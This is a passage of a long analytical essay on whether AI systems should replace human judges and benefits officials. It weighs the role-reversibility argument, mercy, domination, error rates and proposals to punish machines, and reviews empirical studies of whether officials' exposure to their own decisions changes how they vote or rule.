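Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that other values can outweigh role-reversibility, but they don't say how much weight it should have. Suppose, with invented figures, that juries in some state wrongly convict 40 people a year. If machines would wrongly convict 39, someone who cares at all about self-rule can reasonably keep the juries. If machines would wrongly convict 4, keeping the juries means convicting 36 more innocent people every year so that verdicts remain a democratic act.

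They also don't settle which decisions need a role-reversible decider. Henderson (2019), writing alone, took up part of this question in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, which compared the two lawyers in a criminal trial. American prosecutors can decline to bring a charge, and courts can rarely review that choice, so the prosecutor's role seems to include a decision that ought to stay with a human. Defence lawyers have no such power over anyone, and a machine could do their whole job as it is usually understood. Henderson concluded that the United States might have both robot prosecutors and robot defenders within decades, provided that humans keep a few decisions.

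His comparison suggests a workable test of whether a role includes the power to decide what happens to another person. In a benefits office, the test would permit a program that helps a claimant fill in her form, finds her missing payslips or drafts her appeal, but would require a justification for one that refuses her claim. It gives no clear answer for software that ranks claims for investigation, because the ranking has no legal effect but determines which claimants will have to spend weeks finding bank statements.

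Existing courts often fail the requirement themselves. Henderson (2025), in *In Defense of Pardons*, calls current American criminal justice "woefully non-role-reversible". Someone who cares about the ideal can treat this failure as a reason for reform, with more jury trials and fewer people shut out of jury service. But an official who wants to automate can reply that little role-reversibility is lost by replacing a human who was never really exposed to the kind of decision he makes. This reply weakens the argument in the very offices where automation is spreading fastest. If salaried officials who will never claim food aid already decide who receives it, replacing them loses less than replacing a jury would, and the case against the software has to rest more on errors, appeals and accountability.

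### Robot judges for robot defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not object to machines as such. They write that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it includes robot defendants. Henderson also leaves room for machines in his article on lawyers, where he says that the decisions he wants to protect need a human "or at least role-reversible" decider.

This follows from the premises, because the only objection to a machine judge is that it cannot trade places with the people it judges. If robots were subject to the same criminal law as humans, and could be charged and made to suffer for their crimes, a robot judge could truthfully say that someone else happened to be in the dock that day. Whether anything could count as punishing a machine is a separate dispute. The defendant would also have to be able to say her part truthfully, so humans would have to be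 eligible to judge robots. And because the monologues refer to rules that "we" impose on ourselves, robots would have to belong to the community that makes the law, presumably with some share in making it.

The condition is far more demanding than the phrase "robot defendants" suggests. To meet it, a state would have to admit machines as something close to fellow citizens. A law that made software liable to fines, with the manufacturer paying, would not be enough. A public that only wants faster benefit decisions has no reason to give machines that standing.

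The philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) that role-reversibility only serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it.

### Mercy

In their second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, the law professors Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". They place the idea in a history of thought about criminal justice that runs from Anaximander, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, through Aristotle to the Roman Stoic Seneca.

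The argument depends heavily on which of two things "mercy" means. Suppose a statute sets a minimum of three years in prison for anyone who breaks into a house with a weapon. A hiker caught in a blizzard, with a knife on his belt, breaks into an empty cabin and sleeps there. Three years would be absurd, because the legislature was thinking of burglars. A judge who corrects the general law to fit this case, which Aristotle called equity, gives the hiker what he deserves. Now suppose a judge knows that an ordinary burglar deserves his three years but sends him home after one. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* reserves the word mercy for this kind of leniency, an undeserved grace that doesn't deny the wrong. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, likewise distinguishes justice, which concerns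 what people deserve, from mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain.

That definition can be applied to automated sentencing. Suppose a designer wants a merciful sentencing program and adds a rule that first offenders with young children serve half the usual term. Every such offender is then entitled to the shorter term and could appeal a full one. The designer has written a gentler law, and the shorter term is what these offenders are due under it. Suppose she then replaces the rule with one that halves one sentence in fifty at random. Nobody is entitled to a shorter term now, but those who get one get it by chance, and no one has decided to spare them. Mercy seems to require someone who could rightly punish but holds back for the sake of the particular offender.

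Role-reversibility gives a judge a motive for mercy. Seneca suggests how in *On Mercy*, where he remarks that most of those who conduct trials have broken the law under which they try others, and that everyone has done wrong, some more seriously than others. A judge who remembers driving home drunk at twenty, and getting away with it, knows that the drunk driver before her deserves his sentence and that she might have deserved one too. Her memory doesn't reduce his guilt or entitle him to a lighter sentence, but it gives her a reason to be gentle. A program has no such past, and nothing it does exposes it to the sentence it hands down.

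This is a good argument that a list of rules cannot be merciful, but "even in principle" is a stronger claim. A language model doesn't follow a list of rules its designers wrote, and if one recommended a light sentence for a burglar, perhaps no one could state a rule that entitled him to it. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would have to say that this still isn't mercy, because the model had nothing to hold back from and could never need mercy itself. That may be true, but it repeats the original argument about trading places, so anyone who rejected that argument has no new reason to change their mind. The account of Brennan-Marquez's lecture is more cautious than the article and describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than the rest of judgement.

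The distinction from equity also limits how much courts would lose through automation. Most requests for leniency cite the defendant's youth, an illness, threats against them or a family that depends on them. Lawyers appeal to equity when they present these facts as reasons why the usual penalty is too harsh in a particular case. A machine might handle such appeals well, since it can compare one hardship with thousands of others. The claim that mercy cannot be automated applies only to leniency beyond what the defendant deserves.

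Some philosophers would be glad to see judges lose the capacity for mercy. *Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and cites Dan Markel, who thought it would undermine reciprocity and fair dealing for both victim and offender. Markel's objection is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez because they set out to protect reciprocity. If two burglars deserve the same sentence but one serves three years and the other serves one, the first can complain that the judge did not treat them as equals. Others, including Martha Nussbaum, Antony Duff and Carol Steiker, defend mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need these defenders to be right, since on Murphy's view a judge incapable of mercy would be an improvement.

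Mercy is also harder to reconcile with role-reversibility than their article suggests. Seneca addressed *On Mercy* to the emperor Nero and defined mercy as a superior's leniency in punishing an inferior. Nero could spare people because no one could judge him. The modern counterpart is the pardon. Because he supports role-reversible justice, Henderson has some sympathy with critics who ask why one member of the elite should override the people, even to be kind. He still defends pardons, arguing that present courts are so far from reversible that they need another source of mercy, and that even a properly reversible system might need one because people are prone to anger.

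Role-reversibility doesn't guarantee mercy if ordinary people who could trade places with the defendant may still be too angry to show it. Nor does mercy strictly require role-reversibility if a president can be merciful from a position that hardly any defendant will ever occupy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say only that role-reversibility "facilitates" mercy. But this weaker link leaves room for an arrangement they would dislike, in which a court lets a machine fix the sentence each offender deserves and leaves an elected official free to shorten it. The defendant would keep her chance of mercy, even though her judge could never have been in her place.

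## Objections to the argument, and the replies

### A rule and the ends it serves

Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that role-reversibility is a formal ideal of democratic government, and a necessary one while judges are human. But he argues that it serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. On this view, role-reversibility works much like the rule children often use when sharing a cake, that whoever cuts it takes the last slice. The cutter is careful because any unfairness would leave her with less. If a machine could cut exactly equal slices, the rule would be pointless, even though the machine has no stake in the result. He also draws the general lesson that disruptive technologies can separate formal and substantive ideals that may have gone together for centuries, so people should assess each on its own.

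The strength of this objection depends on what ends role-reversibility serves. In *Rule by Automation*, the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022) describe one possible end from the republican tradition, which is to make harsh decisions less likely by having decision-makers live under their own decisions. If that is the point of role-reversibility, Ebrahimi Afrouzi is probably right, because designers can cap the penalties a program imposes and auditors can measure how harsh it is. Much the same is true of the older arguments from incentive and knowledge.

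Defenders of role-reversibility can reply that equal standing is not a further end of this kind. If a program could predict elections perfectly, a country could install the winner without holding a vote. It would get the same government, but most democrats would think its citizens had lost something, because having a vote is part of what makes them equals. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can say the same about judging. If equality between citizens partly consists in being able to trade places, a machine cannot provide that equality in some other way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection therefore removes most of the practical reasons for wanting an exposed judge, but it does not remove the reason based on equal standing.

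Ebrahimi Afrouzi himself opposes AI judges. He argues that a legal decision needs the right rationale as well as the right outcome, and that AI can't supply that rationale because it reasons from correlations. This objection has nothing to do with trading places. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he imagines a creature that uses only statistical patterns in texts to predict, word for word, what any human judge would have written. The creature rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, it can say only that certain patterns of characters tend to go with others. That accounts for the ruling but gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi compares it with a human judge whose whole explanation is that judges who have missed lunch tend to be harsher.

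In Ebrahimi Afrouzi's example, the creature's ruling matches the human judge's word for word, so it contains the human judge's reasons, and Tom can read them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi therefore has to say that the reasons must have produced the decision and can't merely appear in it. This matters in the humanities grants case, where ChatGPT's explanations didn't record how it reached "Yes". Still, a lawyer can check a written reason against the statute wherever it came from, and some human judges settle on a result first and look for reasons afterwards. The argument also doesn't seem to cover programs that follow fixed rules, because they apply the tests in a statute and don't rely on correlations.

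### Whether software can dominate anyone

Sparks and Jayaram make the more ambitious claim that replacing officials with software can make citizens freer and more equal. They rely on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which a person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if the agent never uses it. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if he never interferes with her, because she depends on his staying kind. Domination requires an agent who can interfere intentionally and whose power nobody controls, so a flood that ruins a farmer doesn't dominate him. Pettit's practical test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

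Laws reduce domination by controlling what officials may do, but someone still has to apply them. When an official decides whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an interview, the claimant depends on the official's will. Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable under four conditions:

- People can contest the decision, and the state can punish abuse.
- The decision-maker is someone whom people have good reason to trust by local standards.
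- Citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain the decision-maker.
- Those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept or at least see as relevant.

If all four hold, Pettit says, a person who loses has had "tough luck" and has no reason to suspect a hostile will.

Sparks and Jayaram disagree. In their example, citizens acting as equals allow police officers to search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", and people can contest a search afterwards. Because the standard is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer's judgement, so anyone stopped on the street still depends on what the officer chooses to do. Sparks and Jayaram add that trust in officials is hard to secure in practice. Pettit might answer that discretion is unavoidable, because without effective administration citizens would dominate one another. But discretion is avoidable if software can apply the rules.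 Software has no will, so on Pettit's account it can't dominate anyone. It applies the same criteria to everybody, and a claimant's treatment doesn't depend on flattery or an official's mood.

An obvious objection is that software is a tool of the people who make it. Sparks and Jayaram point out that laws, too, can simply transmit the will of legislators. Even then, they argue, people are better off under general rules than under officials who decide case by case, because they know where they stand and don't need to curry favour. They set three further conditions for software to avoid transmitting anyone's private will. The people's representatives, or those they delegate authority to, must introduce it, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm would fail if it merely encoded the bankers' interests.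 In their view, a public system that met the conditions would be an ideal public servant.

Sparks and Jayaram defend automation only under the right conditions, and several real systems fall short of them. DOGE's staff asked ChatGPT about "DEI" without defining it, so no grant holder could have known in advance what would count against them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions keeps some of the criteria in its trial model confidential, which sacrifices some of the predictability that Sparks and Jayaram value. Robert Austin could not find anyone in Texas with whom to contest his refusal. These failures don't refute the argument, but they make it hard to use in defense of existing programs.

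The conditions also raise a problem of consistency. They closely resemble the conditions under which Pettit accepts human discretion, and Sparks and Jayaram think those aren't enough to make a police officer's discretion harmless. Sparks and Jayaram therefore need to explain why similar conditions are enough for a software designer. Their best answer is that the designer decides in general terms and in advance, with no particular claimant in mind. This works for a program that rarely changes and whose rules are public. It works less well if a manager can raise the threshold for refusal and affect every claimant in the country within hours. Automation can therefore take discretion away from front-line staff and concentrate it among the few people who control the program.

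A further difficulty is that human discretion comes back if claimants can appeal to a human. Sparks and Jayaram accept this and say it may be a reason to automate appeals too. They add that automating only the first decision is still worthwhile, because a refusal does harm even if someone later reverses it. Engin and colleagues, who insist that every challenge must eventually reach a human, would reject fully automated appeals. An automated appeal is also a poor safeguard if the appeal program contains the same misreading of the law as the program that made the first decision.

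Some republicans deny that domination needs an agent. Sparks and Jayaram discuss an example by the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, in which a mugger waits in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman. But the authorities would punish him effectively for attacking a man, so his power over men doesn't reflect any difference in standing. Gädeke thinks that women in the park suffer domination and men don't, because society systematically disempowers women, whether or not a mugger turns up. If she is right, a system can dominate people by giving them a lower status, so software could dominate people even though it has no will.

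Sparks and Jayaram reply that automation also promotes equal status. They use Paul Gowder's account of the rule of law, which has three requirements. Regularity means officials use force only under reasonable, good-faith readings of existing rules. Generality means the law draws no irrelevant distinctions between people. Publicity means people know the rules, receive reasonable explanations and can argue about how the rules apply to them. A program never acts in bad faith, and designers can restrict it to permitted factors, so it may do well on regularity and generality. Sparks and Jayaram also borrow Niko Kolodny's thought about laws inherited from earlier generations. The dead can't be anyone's social superiors, so obeying their laws puts nobody beneath them, and the same seems true of obeying software.

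They make no similar argument for publicity, the requirement that Texas most clearly failed to meet in Austin's case. Equal treatment by the program doesn't guarantee equal status either. Suppose a government assigns wealthy taxpayers a named official who returns their calls, while people who claim benefits deal only with software. The software might treat every claimant identically, but the government would still be telling claimants that they matter less.

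Sparks and Jayaram end their article with doubts about their own case. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sentencing them to prison would feel uneasy, even if the sentence were perfectly just. Their explanation is that officials and citizens can judge each other, whereas in a caste system the lower castes are not supposed to blame the upper ones. People can criticise a program, but when they blame or resent someone, they are responding to that person's attitude towards them, and a program has no attitude. An official who has to face a claimant's resentment is vulnerable too, so each depends on the other. The designer of the software is also open to blame, but she is remote from the claimant and may say, sometimes truthfully, that she couldn't have foreseen the result.

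Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much it matters that decision-makers be open to blame. They compare its absence to a marriage in which the partners share every decision equally but are never open to each other's blame or resentment. Something seems to be missing from that marriage, but they concede that society isn't like a marriage and that being able to criticise may be enough. Being open to blame also differs from being exposed to a decision's consequences. A rich tribunal judge who will never claim a benefit can still feel a claimant's anger, while an official behind a telephone loop never hears it.

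The domination argument is strongest when a rule leaves little to decide and the public controls any change to the program. In those cases, keeping human discretion gives officials power over claimants without an obvious benefit. When a rule leaves a lot open, someone has to decide how to apply it, and claimants can more easily confront an official who decides in front of them than a designer who decided a year earlier.

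### Officials who will never be on the other side

Human officials rarely trade places with the people they judge. Sparks and Jayaram argue that if a machine's inability to do so makes its decisions objectionable, much of human government is objectionable too.

A judge can be subject to the same law as a defendant but hardly exposed to what it does to him. If she sets bail at $2,000 for a defendant with $300 in the bank, he stays in jail until trial and may lose his job. If she faced the same charge and the same bail, she would pay it and go home. A judge who shares a defendant's legal position can also completely misread him. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral…*, van Grunsven points out that some people find it hard to see others as expressive beings who act for themselves and deserve a response. Her example is encounters between autistic and non-autistic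 people.

An official who decides asylum claims in her own country is a citizen there, so her country could never refuse her asylum. Frank Pasquale's review for Jotwell holds that anyone who dispenses justice must be eligible to be subject to the laws they apply. Unlike the judge, the asylum official doesn't meet that standard.

One might answer that the official could have been born in the applicant's country, but a king's subject could also have been born a prince, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reject rule by kings. Sparks and Jayaram make the same point by imagining a society that picks its lifetime rulers at random when they are children. Every ruler could have been a subject, but nobody would call their decisions democratic. The possibility of trading places therefore has to remain open after the official takes office. The asylum official would be in the applicant's position only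 in the remote event that her own country collapsed and she had to seek refuge in another.

The argument from self-rule also doesn't cover asylum seekers. It starts from the premise that people in a democracy impose their rules on themselves, but an asylum seeker has no vote in the country that judges her. A human official can't truthfully tell her that "we" imposed this rule on ourselves. Replacing the official with software doesn't reduce her self-rule, because she had none. She may still need a human to hear her testimony or answer for a mistake, but for reasons other than self-rule.

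For bail, the objection shows a failure of practice more than a fault in the ideal. Widespread tax evasion, likewise, doesn't show that people owe no tax. Besides widening jury service, governments could abolish cash bail and hire officials who have needed the services they administer. Those reforms also answer the official who says that nothing is lost by automating the job of a colleague who doesn't bear the consequences. An agency can give that job to someone who is more exposed to them, but not after it has abolished the post. If it later wants a person to make the decision again, the experienced staff may have gone.

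The possibility of reform is a reason for caution only if the reforms are likely. A claimant gains little from an official who could in theory be a former claimant but never is. Even a perfectly reformed office would not meet the ideal where the law prevents officials and claimants from ever exchanging places, as it does in most asylum cases.

### The price in wrong decisions

In the invented benefits agency, keeping the staff instead of the software means 3,000 extra mistakes a year. For any one person, the chance of a wrong decision rises from 2% to 5%. If every mistake goes against the affected person, and *L* is what she loses from one, she loses an extra 0.03 × *L* on average when a human decides. She should want a human decision only if being judged by someone who could be in her place is worth more to her than that.

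Suppose the same error rates applied to parking fines and prison terms, so that using a human instead of a machine raised the chance of a wrongful penalty by 3 percentage points in both cases. The expected loss would be $1.80 for a $60 fine and about 22 days in prison for a two-year sentence. Most drivers probably wouldn't pay even $1.80 to have a fellow citizen read the meter. A defendant may care much more about who judges her, but an expected 22 days in prison is a lot to accept for a human judge. Higher stakes make a human judge more valuable and a mistake more harmful, so we can't determine who should make a decision from its seriousness alone.

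Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a human verdict benefits the whole community as well as the defendant, because it lets the community govern itself, and that a community might reasonably accept some extra risk of error in return. But that risk falls on defendants, including innocent ones, while everyone else gets the benefit. Letting each defendant choose would be fairer. Defendants in US federal courts can already give up a jury trial if the prosecution and the judge agree, and a state could offer a similar choice between a human and a machine. If most innocent people chose the machine, it would be hard to tell them that their fellow citizens' self-government mattered more.

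The error totals also may not show who suffers. Suppose 4,000 of the staff's mistakes are payments to people who don't qualify and 1,000 are refusals of people who do, while the software makes 500 wrongful payments and 1,500 wrongful refusals. The software makes fewer mistakes overall but refuses support to 500 more eligible people. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful payment could prefer the staff without caring about exposure. The same applies to criminal courts, where convicting an innocent person is usually thought worse than acquitting a guilty one.

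An error rate also needs a standard of correctness. A parking system's error rate has a clear meaning because it is a question of fact whether a car overstayed. But whether a carer's failure to arrive is "good cause" for missing an interview is partly a question of values. A researcher who reports that software gets 2% of such cases wrong must have compared its decisions with something, perhaps an expert panel's rulings. The 2% is then the rate at which the software disagrees with the panel, and some of the staff's "mistakes" may be reasonable disagreements with the panel.

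In a criminal case, whether a man fired the gun is a question of fact, but whether his fear excuses him and how long he should spend in prison are largely questions of judgement. If software were much better than jurors at establishing who fired the gun, ignoring it would be hard to defend. The court could give jurors the software's findings as evidence and leave the verdict to them. Officials at a benefits agency could likewise use software to check the facts and decide the questions of judgement themselves. How many of the 3,000 mistakes this would prevent depends on how well people use the software's advice, which they may follow even when it is wrong.

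Exposure could justify some extra mistakes where the law leaves a real choice and the agency can put mistakes right, for example by paying a late benefit with interest. It can't plausibly justify 3,000 extra mistakes a year where the facts settle the answer and the losses are grave. Parking fines and prison terms differ mainly in two ways. A city can refund a fine, but no court can give back two years in prison, so accuracy matters more in prison cases. A conviction also expresses the community's blame, which strengthens the case for having people deliver the verdict.

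### Giving a machine something to lose

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once there were robot defendants, which suggests that engineers might solve the problem by exposing machines to consequences. The simplest proposal is a penalty signal, like the numerical penalties that designers already set for errors when they fit a model. A ten-point penalty for each wrongful refusal would make such refusals less likely, which is part of what punishment does.

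The ten-point penalty isn't exposure, because nothing in the procedure shows that the program has lost anything it cared about. The ten points are a number in a calculation. An engineer who resets a thermostat after a cold night also improves its behaviour, but nobody thinks the thermostat has lost anything. The designers also choose the size of the penalty and can set it to zero. If training stops before an agency starts using the program, the program decides real claims without any penalty.

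In *Killer Robots* (2007), an article about autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can punish a machine unless it can suffer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment less strictly, requiring only pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". By this definition, a convict who enjoys prison has still been punished, and perhaps a machine that feels nothing could be punished too.

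In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch (2019) compared machines with corporations, which have no feelings but can still be convicted of crimes. They found that a coherent theoretical case could be made for punishing AI, because punishment might deter others and express society's condemnation of what had happened. But they concluded that punishing AI wasn't justified, because it might have significant drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

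Being punishable by law isn't enough for role-reversibility, as the comparison with corporations shows. A court can fine a corporation, and its shareholders bear the loss, but nobody would put the corporation on a jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want a judge who is vulnerable to judgement, and treating a machine as a legal person wouldn't make it vulnerable.

A machine with interests of its own would be a more serious candidate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. They aimed to reduce conflict between humans and AI systems that pursue their own goals, but their proposal would also give such a system something a court could take away. Losing money would set back its goals whether or not it felt anything. Such a loss comes closer to exposure than a penalty signal does,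 and it might be enough for Taleb and Sandis, who allow the decision-maker's loss to differ in kind from the victim's. The loss still wouldn't teach the machine what it is like to go without food, or make it a fellow citizen of the person it judges.

If machines could suffer, they might meet Sparrow's condition, but this would create a new moral problem. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. A government that built a judge capable of suffering so that the judge could be punished would be creating a potential victim to make its own decisions look fairer. It would need a very good reason to do that when human judges are already available.

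Punishment also requires the offender to remain the same person between the offence and the penalty. The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* calls the difficulty for AI the "versioning problem". The developer may retrain or replace a model before a court hears the appeal against its decision, so the system that made the decision may no longer exist to answer for it. Retraining is an odd punishment because the more it changes the model, the less clear it is that the model being punished is the one that made the decision. If an agency runs a thousand copies of one model and one copy wrongly refuses a claim, it is also unclear whether to penalise that copy or all of them.

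A machine that could really be punished would also weaken the argument that machines can't dominate. Sparks and Jayaram rely on software having no will, and they set aside highly advanced AI that might have something equivalent to one. A machine with goals, property and a reason to protect them could use its power over claimants for its own ends. Citizens would then need to control it much as they control human officials, which might be harder. Benefits agencies can use Sparks and Jayaram's argument only if their software has no will, so they can't also claim that it has something to lose.

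## Evidence on whether exposure changes what officials decide

If incentive, knowledge or restraint is a good reason for officials to live under their own decisions, exposed officials should decide differently from protected ones. To test this, researchers need a source of exposure unrelated to officials' opinions. Comparing rich officials with poor ones wouldn't work, because the two groups also differ in party, schooling and the voters who elected them. Several researchers have instead used the sex of officials' children.

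### Sons of draft age

Some members of the US Congress have been in roughly the position that Taleb and Sandis recommend for people who vote for war, because their own families were subject to the draft. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) studied votes on conscription during the two World Wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War. A conscription law could send a member's 20-year-old son to fight but not his 20-year-old daughter. The member himself was usually too old to serve, so his exposure was indirect, through the risk of losing a son.

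McGuirk and his co-authors found 248 roll-call votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974. Because the wording of a measure could mislead, they read newspaper reports from the time to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft. For example, isolationists supported a 1917 amendment that would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill would have drafted men without first calling for volunteers. The researchers could classify 140 of the roll-call votes, which gave them 26,373 individual votes by 2,287 members with 5,737 children between them. Their main comparison leaves out votes on changing the draft ages and members with no child of draft age. It covers 1,427 members, who cast 9,920 votes on 103 measures.

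Members with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56% of the time, compared with 63% for members with a draft-age daughter and no draft-age son. The gap was 11 percentage points when the researchers controlled for each member's number of children and number of sons, and between 7 and 8 points when they also compared members only with others voting on the same measure.

The comparison identifies a cause because members choose their party and allies but not the sex of their children. The two groups were similar in party, age, income and time in Congress. Fathers of sons might still vote differently for reasons unrelated to the draft, so the researchers checked votes on other subjects and found no difference. Among members with only one son, those whose son was just over the maximum draft age were about 19 points more likely to support conscription than those whose son was just under it. There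 was no such jump among members with only one daughter. The researchers also compared the votes of 711 members before and after a child entered or left the draft age range. The gap was still 6 to 11 points, and a member's fixed convictions can't explain it.

McGuirk and colleagues found that a year after a member's youngest son passed the maximum draft age, the member was about 12 percentage points more likely to support conscription, relative to members whose youngest daughter had passed the same age. The one-year estimate is imprecise, but the three-year estimate is almost the same and more precise. If fearing for a son had taught members what conscription does to families, they should have kept opposing it once he was safe. The researchers conclude that self-interest changed how members voted.

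The members' caution ended when their own risk did. This counts against relying on past experience of a benefit as an incentive for officials to decide like people who might need it. However, most of these fathers had only faced a danger, whereas a former claimant has lived on the benefit and may remember more. The result is also weaker evidence about the practical knowledge that a former claimant brings.

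The effect was large relative to the risk. McGuirk and his co-authors put a registered man's chance of dying in battle at about 0.2%, though a family also had to fear injury, or spend effort and political favours keeping a son out of combat. They estimate that if every member had been exposed, 30 of the 88 votes that conscription's supporters won would have gone the other way. One of these was the Senate's 1970 vote to reject an attempt to effectively end the draft. The estimate applies an effect measured on some members to all of them, so it is a rough guide at best.

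Legislators' exposure to the draft also sometimes conflicted with their accountability to voters. Conscription was popular during the First World War, partly because of government propaganda and censorship, and senators close to an election were more likely to vote for it. Members with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election then. By the Cold War, the draft had become unpopular and these members were no longer at a disadvantage.

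### Daughters of legislators and judges

Having a daughter can expose an official to a decision's consequences indirectly. A congressman's daughter might need an abortion, and he may learn from her what a restriction would mean. In *Female Socialization*, Washington (2008) studied the four Congresses that sat between 1997 and 2005. She found that among members with the same number of children, each additional daughter made liberal votes more likely, particularly on reproductive rights.

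Such a comparison has to hold family size constant. About half of parents with one child have a daughter, compared with about seven in eight parents with three. If members with large families tend to be more conservative, comparing members who have daughters with members who don't would mix up the effect of having daughters with the effect of family size.

Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, applied the same method to 224 judges on the US Courts of Appeals and nearly 1,000 cases that raised gender issues. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, having at least one daughter was associated with a 7% increase in the proportion of cases in which a judge voted in a feminist direction, and having one daughter rather than one son was associated with a 16% increase. The effect came mainly from judges appointed by Republican presidents and, according to a WRVO radio report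 (2014), did not appear in other fields such as bankruptcy.

Glynn and Sen consider several explanations, including learning and protection. If judges learn from a daughter about problems such as sexual harassment at work, the first daughter should make most of the difference, and male judges should change more than female judges, who already know about these problems. If judges want to protect a daughter, they might favour her interests in discrimination cases but become more conservative about abortion. Republican men may have changed more simply because many Democratic appointees already voted the liberal way.

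Later work has cast doubt on the finding about legislators. In *Family Ties*, Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019) studied male members of the five Congresses between 2007 and 2017. After controlling for party, they found that having a daughter predicted neither a member's support for women's issues nor his willingness to co-sponsor women's bills. They suggested that party leaders had gained so much control over votes that family life could no longer influence them.

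Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, extended the data to 20 Congresses, starting in 1981, to test whether party discipline had suppressed the effect. If it had, the effect should have been stronger in the 1980s, when the parties were less polarised, but it was close to zero then too. In the period Washington studied, each extra daughter raised a member's score for votes on women's issues by 0.056, compared with a gap of about 0.65 between Democrats and Republicans. Over all 20 Congresses the estimate was 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.049, so the true effect could be zero or modestly positive. Adjusting for party does not explain the weaker result, because Green and colleagues left party out of their main analysis. Adjusting for it could have hidden an effect if daughters lead some people to become Democrats.

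Green and colleagues found no mistake in Washington's work, and they reproduced her result with their own data for the four Congresses she studied. The members she happened to study showed the effect throughout their careers, but other members didn't. Green and colleagues think the most likely explanation is chance, helped by the way academic publishing works. Researchers can use the sex of officials' children as a natural experiment in any parliament or court, and the studies that find a striking result attract attention while the rest disappear.

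Their warning also applies to the study of judges, although they did not retest its result. Glynn and Sen's result comes from one set of courts and depends mostly on one subgroup, which is a common pattern in this literature. The study of draft-age sons is also a single natural experiment, but its result is harder to explain away because the effect stops when a son passes a particular age. The study of judges has no such cutoff, since abortion law and sex discrimination can concern a father whatever his daughter's age. Votes on conscription in other countries would be a good further test.

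### Choosing for someone else

In laboratory experiments, researchers ask some people to make a risky choice for themselves and others to make the same choice for another person, who will bear the result. If exposure makes people careful, the two groups should choose differently.

On average, people take nearly the same risks when choosing for others as when choosing for themselves. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), pooled many experiments comparing people who chose for others with people who chose for themselves. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports its average effect size as *d* = 0.10, which means that the two groups' average choices differed by a tenth of a standard deviation. If someone picked one person from each group at random and knew only whom each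 was choosing for, their best guess about which took the bigger risk would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, reviewed 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference.

An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. *Risk taking on behalf of others* (Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, 2020) found that fewer people took high risks with other people's money than with their own. Participants also chose safer jobs for others than for themselves, but their choices in a hypothetical lottery did not differ significantly. In these experiments, people with nothing to lose were, if anything, more cautious, unlike Taleb and Sandis's fund manager. But the fund manager gets a share of the gains, and someone choosing for a stranger usually doesn't.

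Being cautious on another person's behalf can also leave them worse off. In Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, participants learned the odds of a gamble by sampling its outcomes. They were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the risky option was worth more on average, so their caution cost the other person money. The experimenters used a separate set of choices to classify participants as pro-social or anti-social. The extra caution appeared only among the anti-social participants, while the pro-social ones chose much the same for others as for themselves. This suggests that goodwill can achieve some of what the older writers expected from exposure, at least when the stakes are small.

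Most of these participants were students or other members of the public, whose jobs don't involve deciding for others. Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, municipal leaders and hospital leaders. They chose between a safe plan and a risky one in situations that resembled their work, such as layoffs during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some chose for themselves, and the rest chose for a client or colleague. Everyone saw the problem twice, with the outcomes described once as gains and once as losses. People took more risks when the outcomes were described as losses, a well-known bias, but whom they were choosing for made no consistent difference. They also reported about the same amount of careful thought and emotion whether they chose for themselves or for someone else.

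These experiments were too small to settle whether there is any difference. The largest, with 590 people, could reliably detect an effect of 0.25 or more, so it would probably have missed one of 0.10. But the experiments make a large effect unlikely among such professionals, at least in hypothetical choices.

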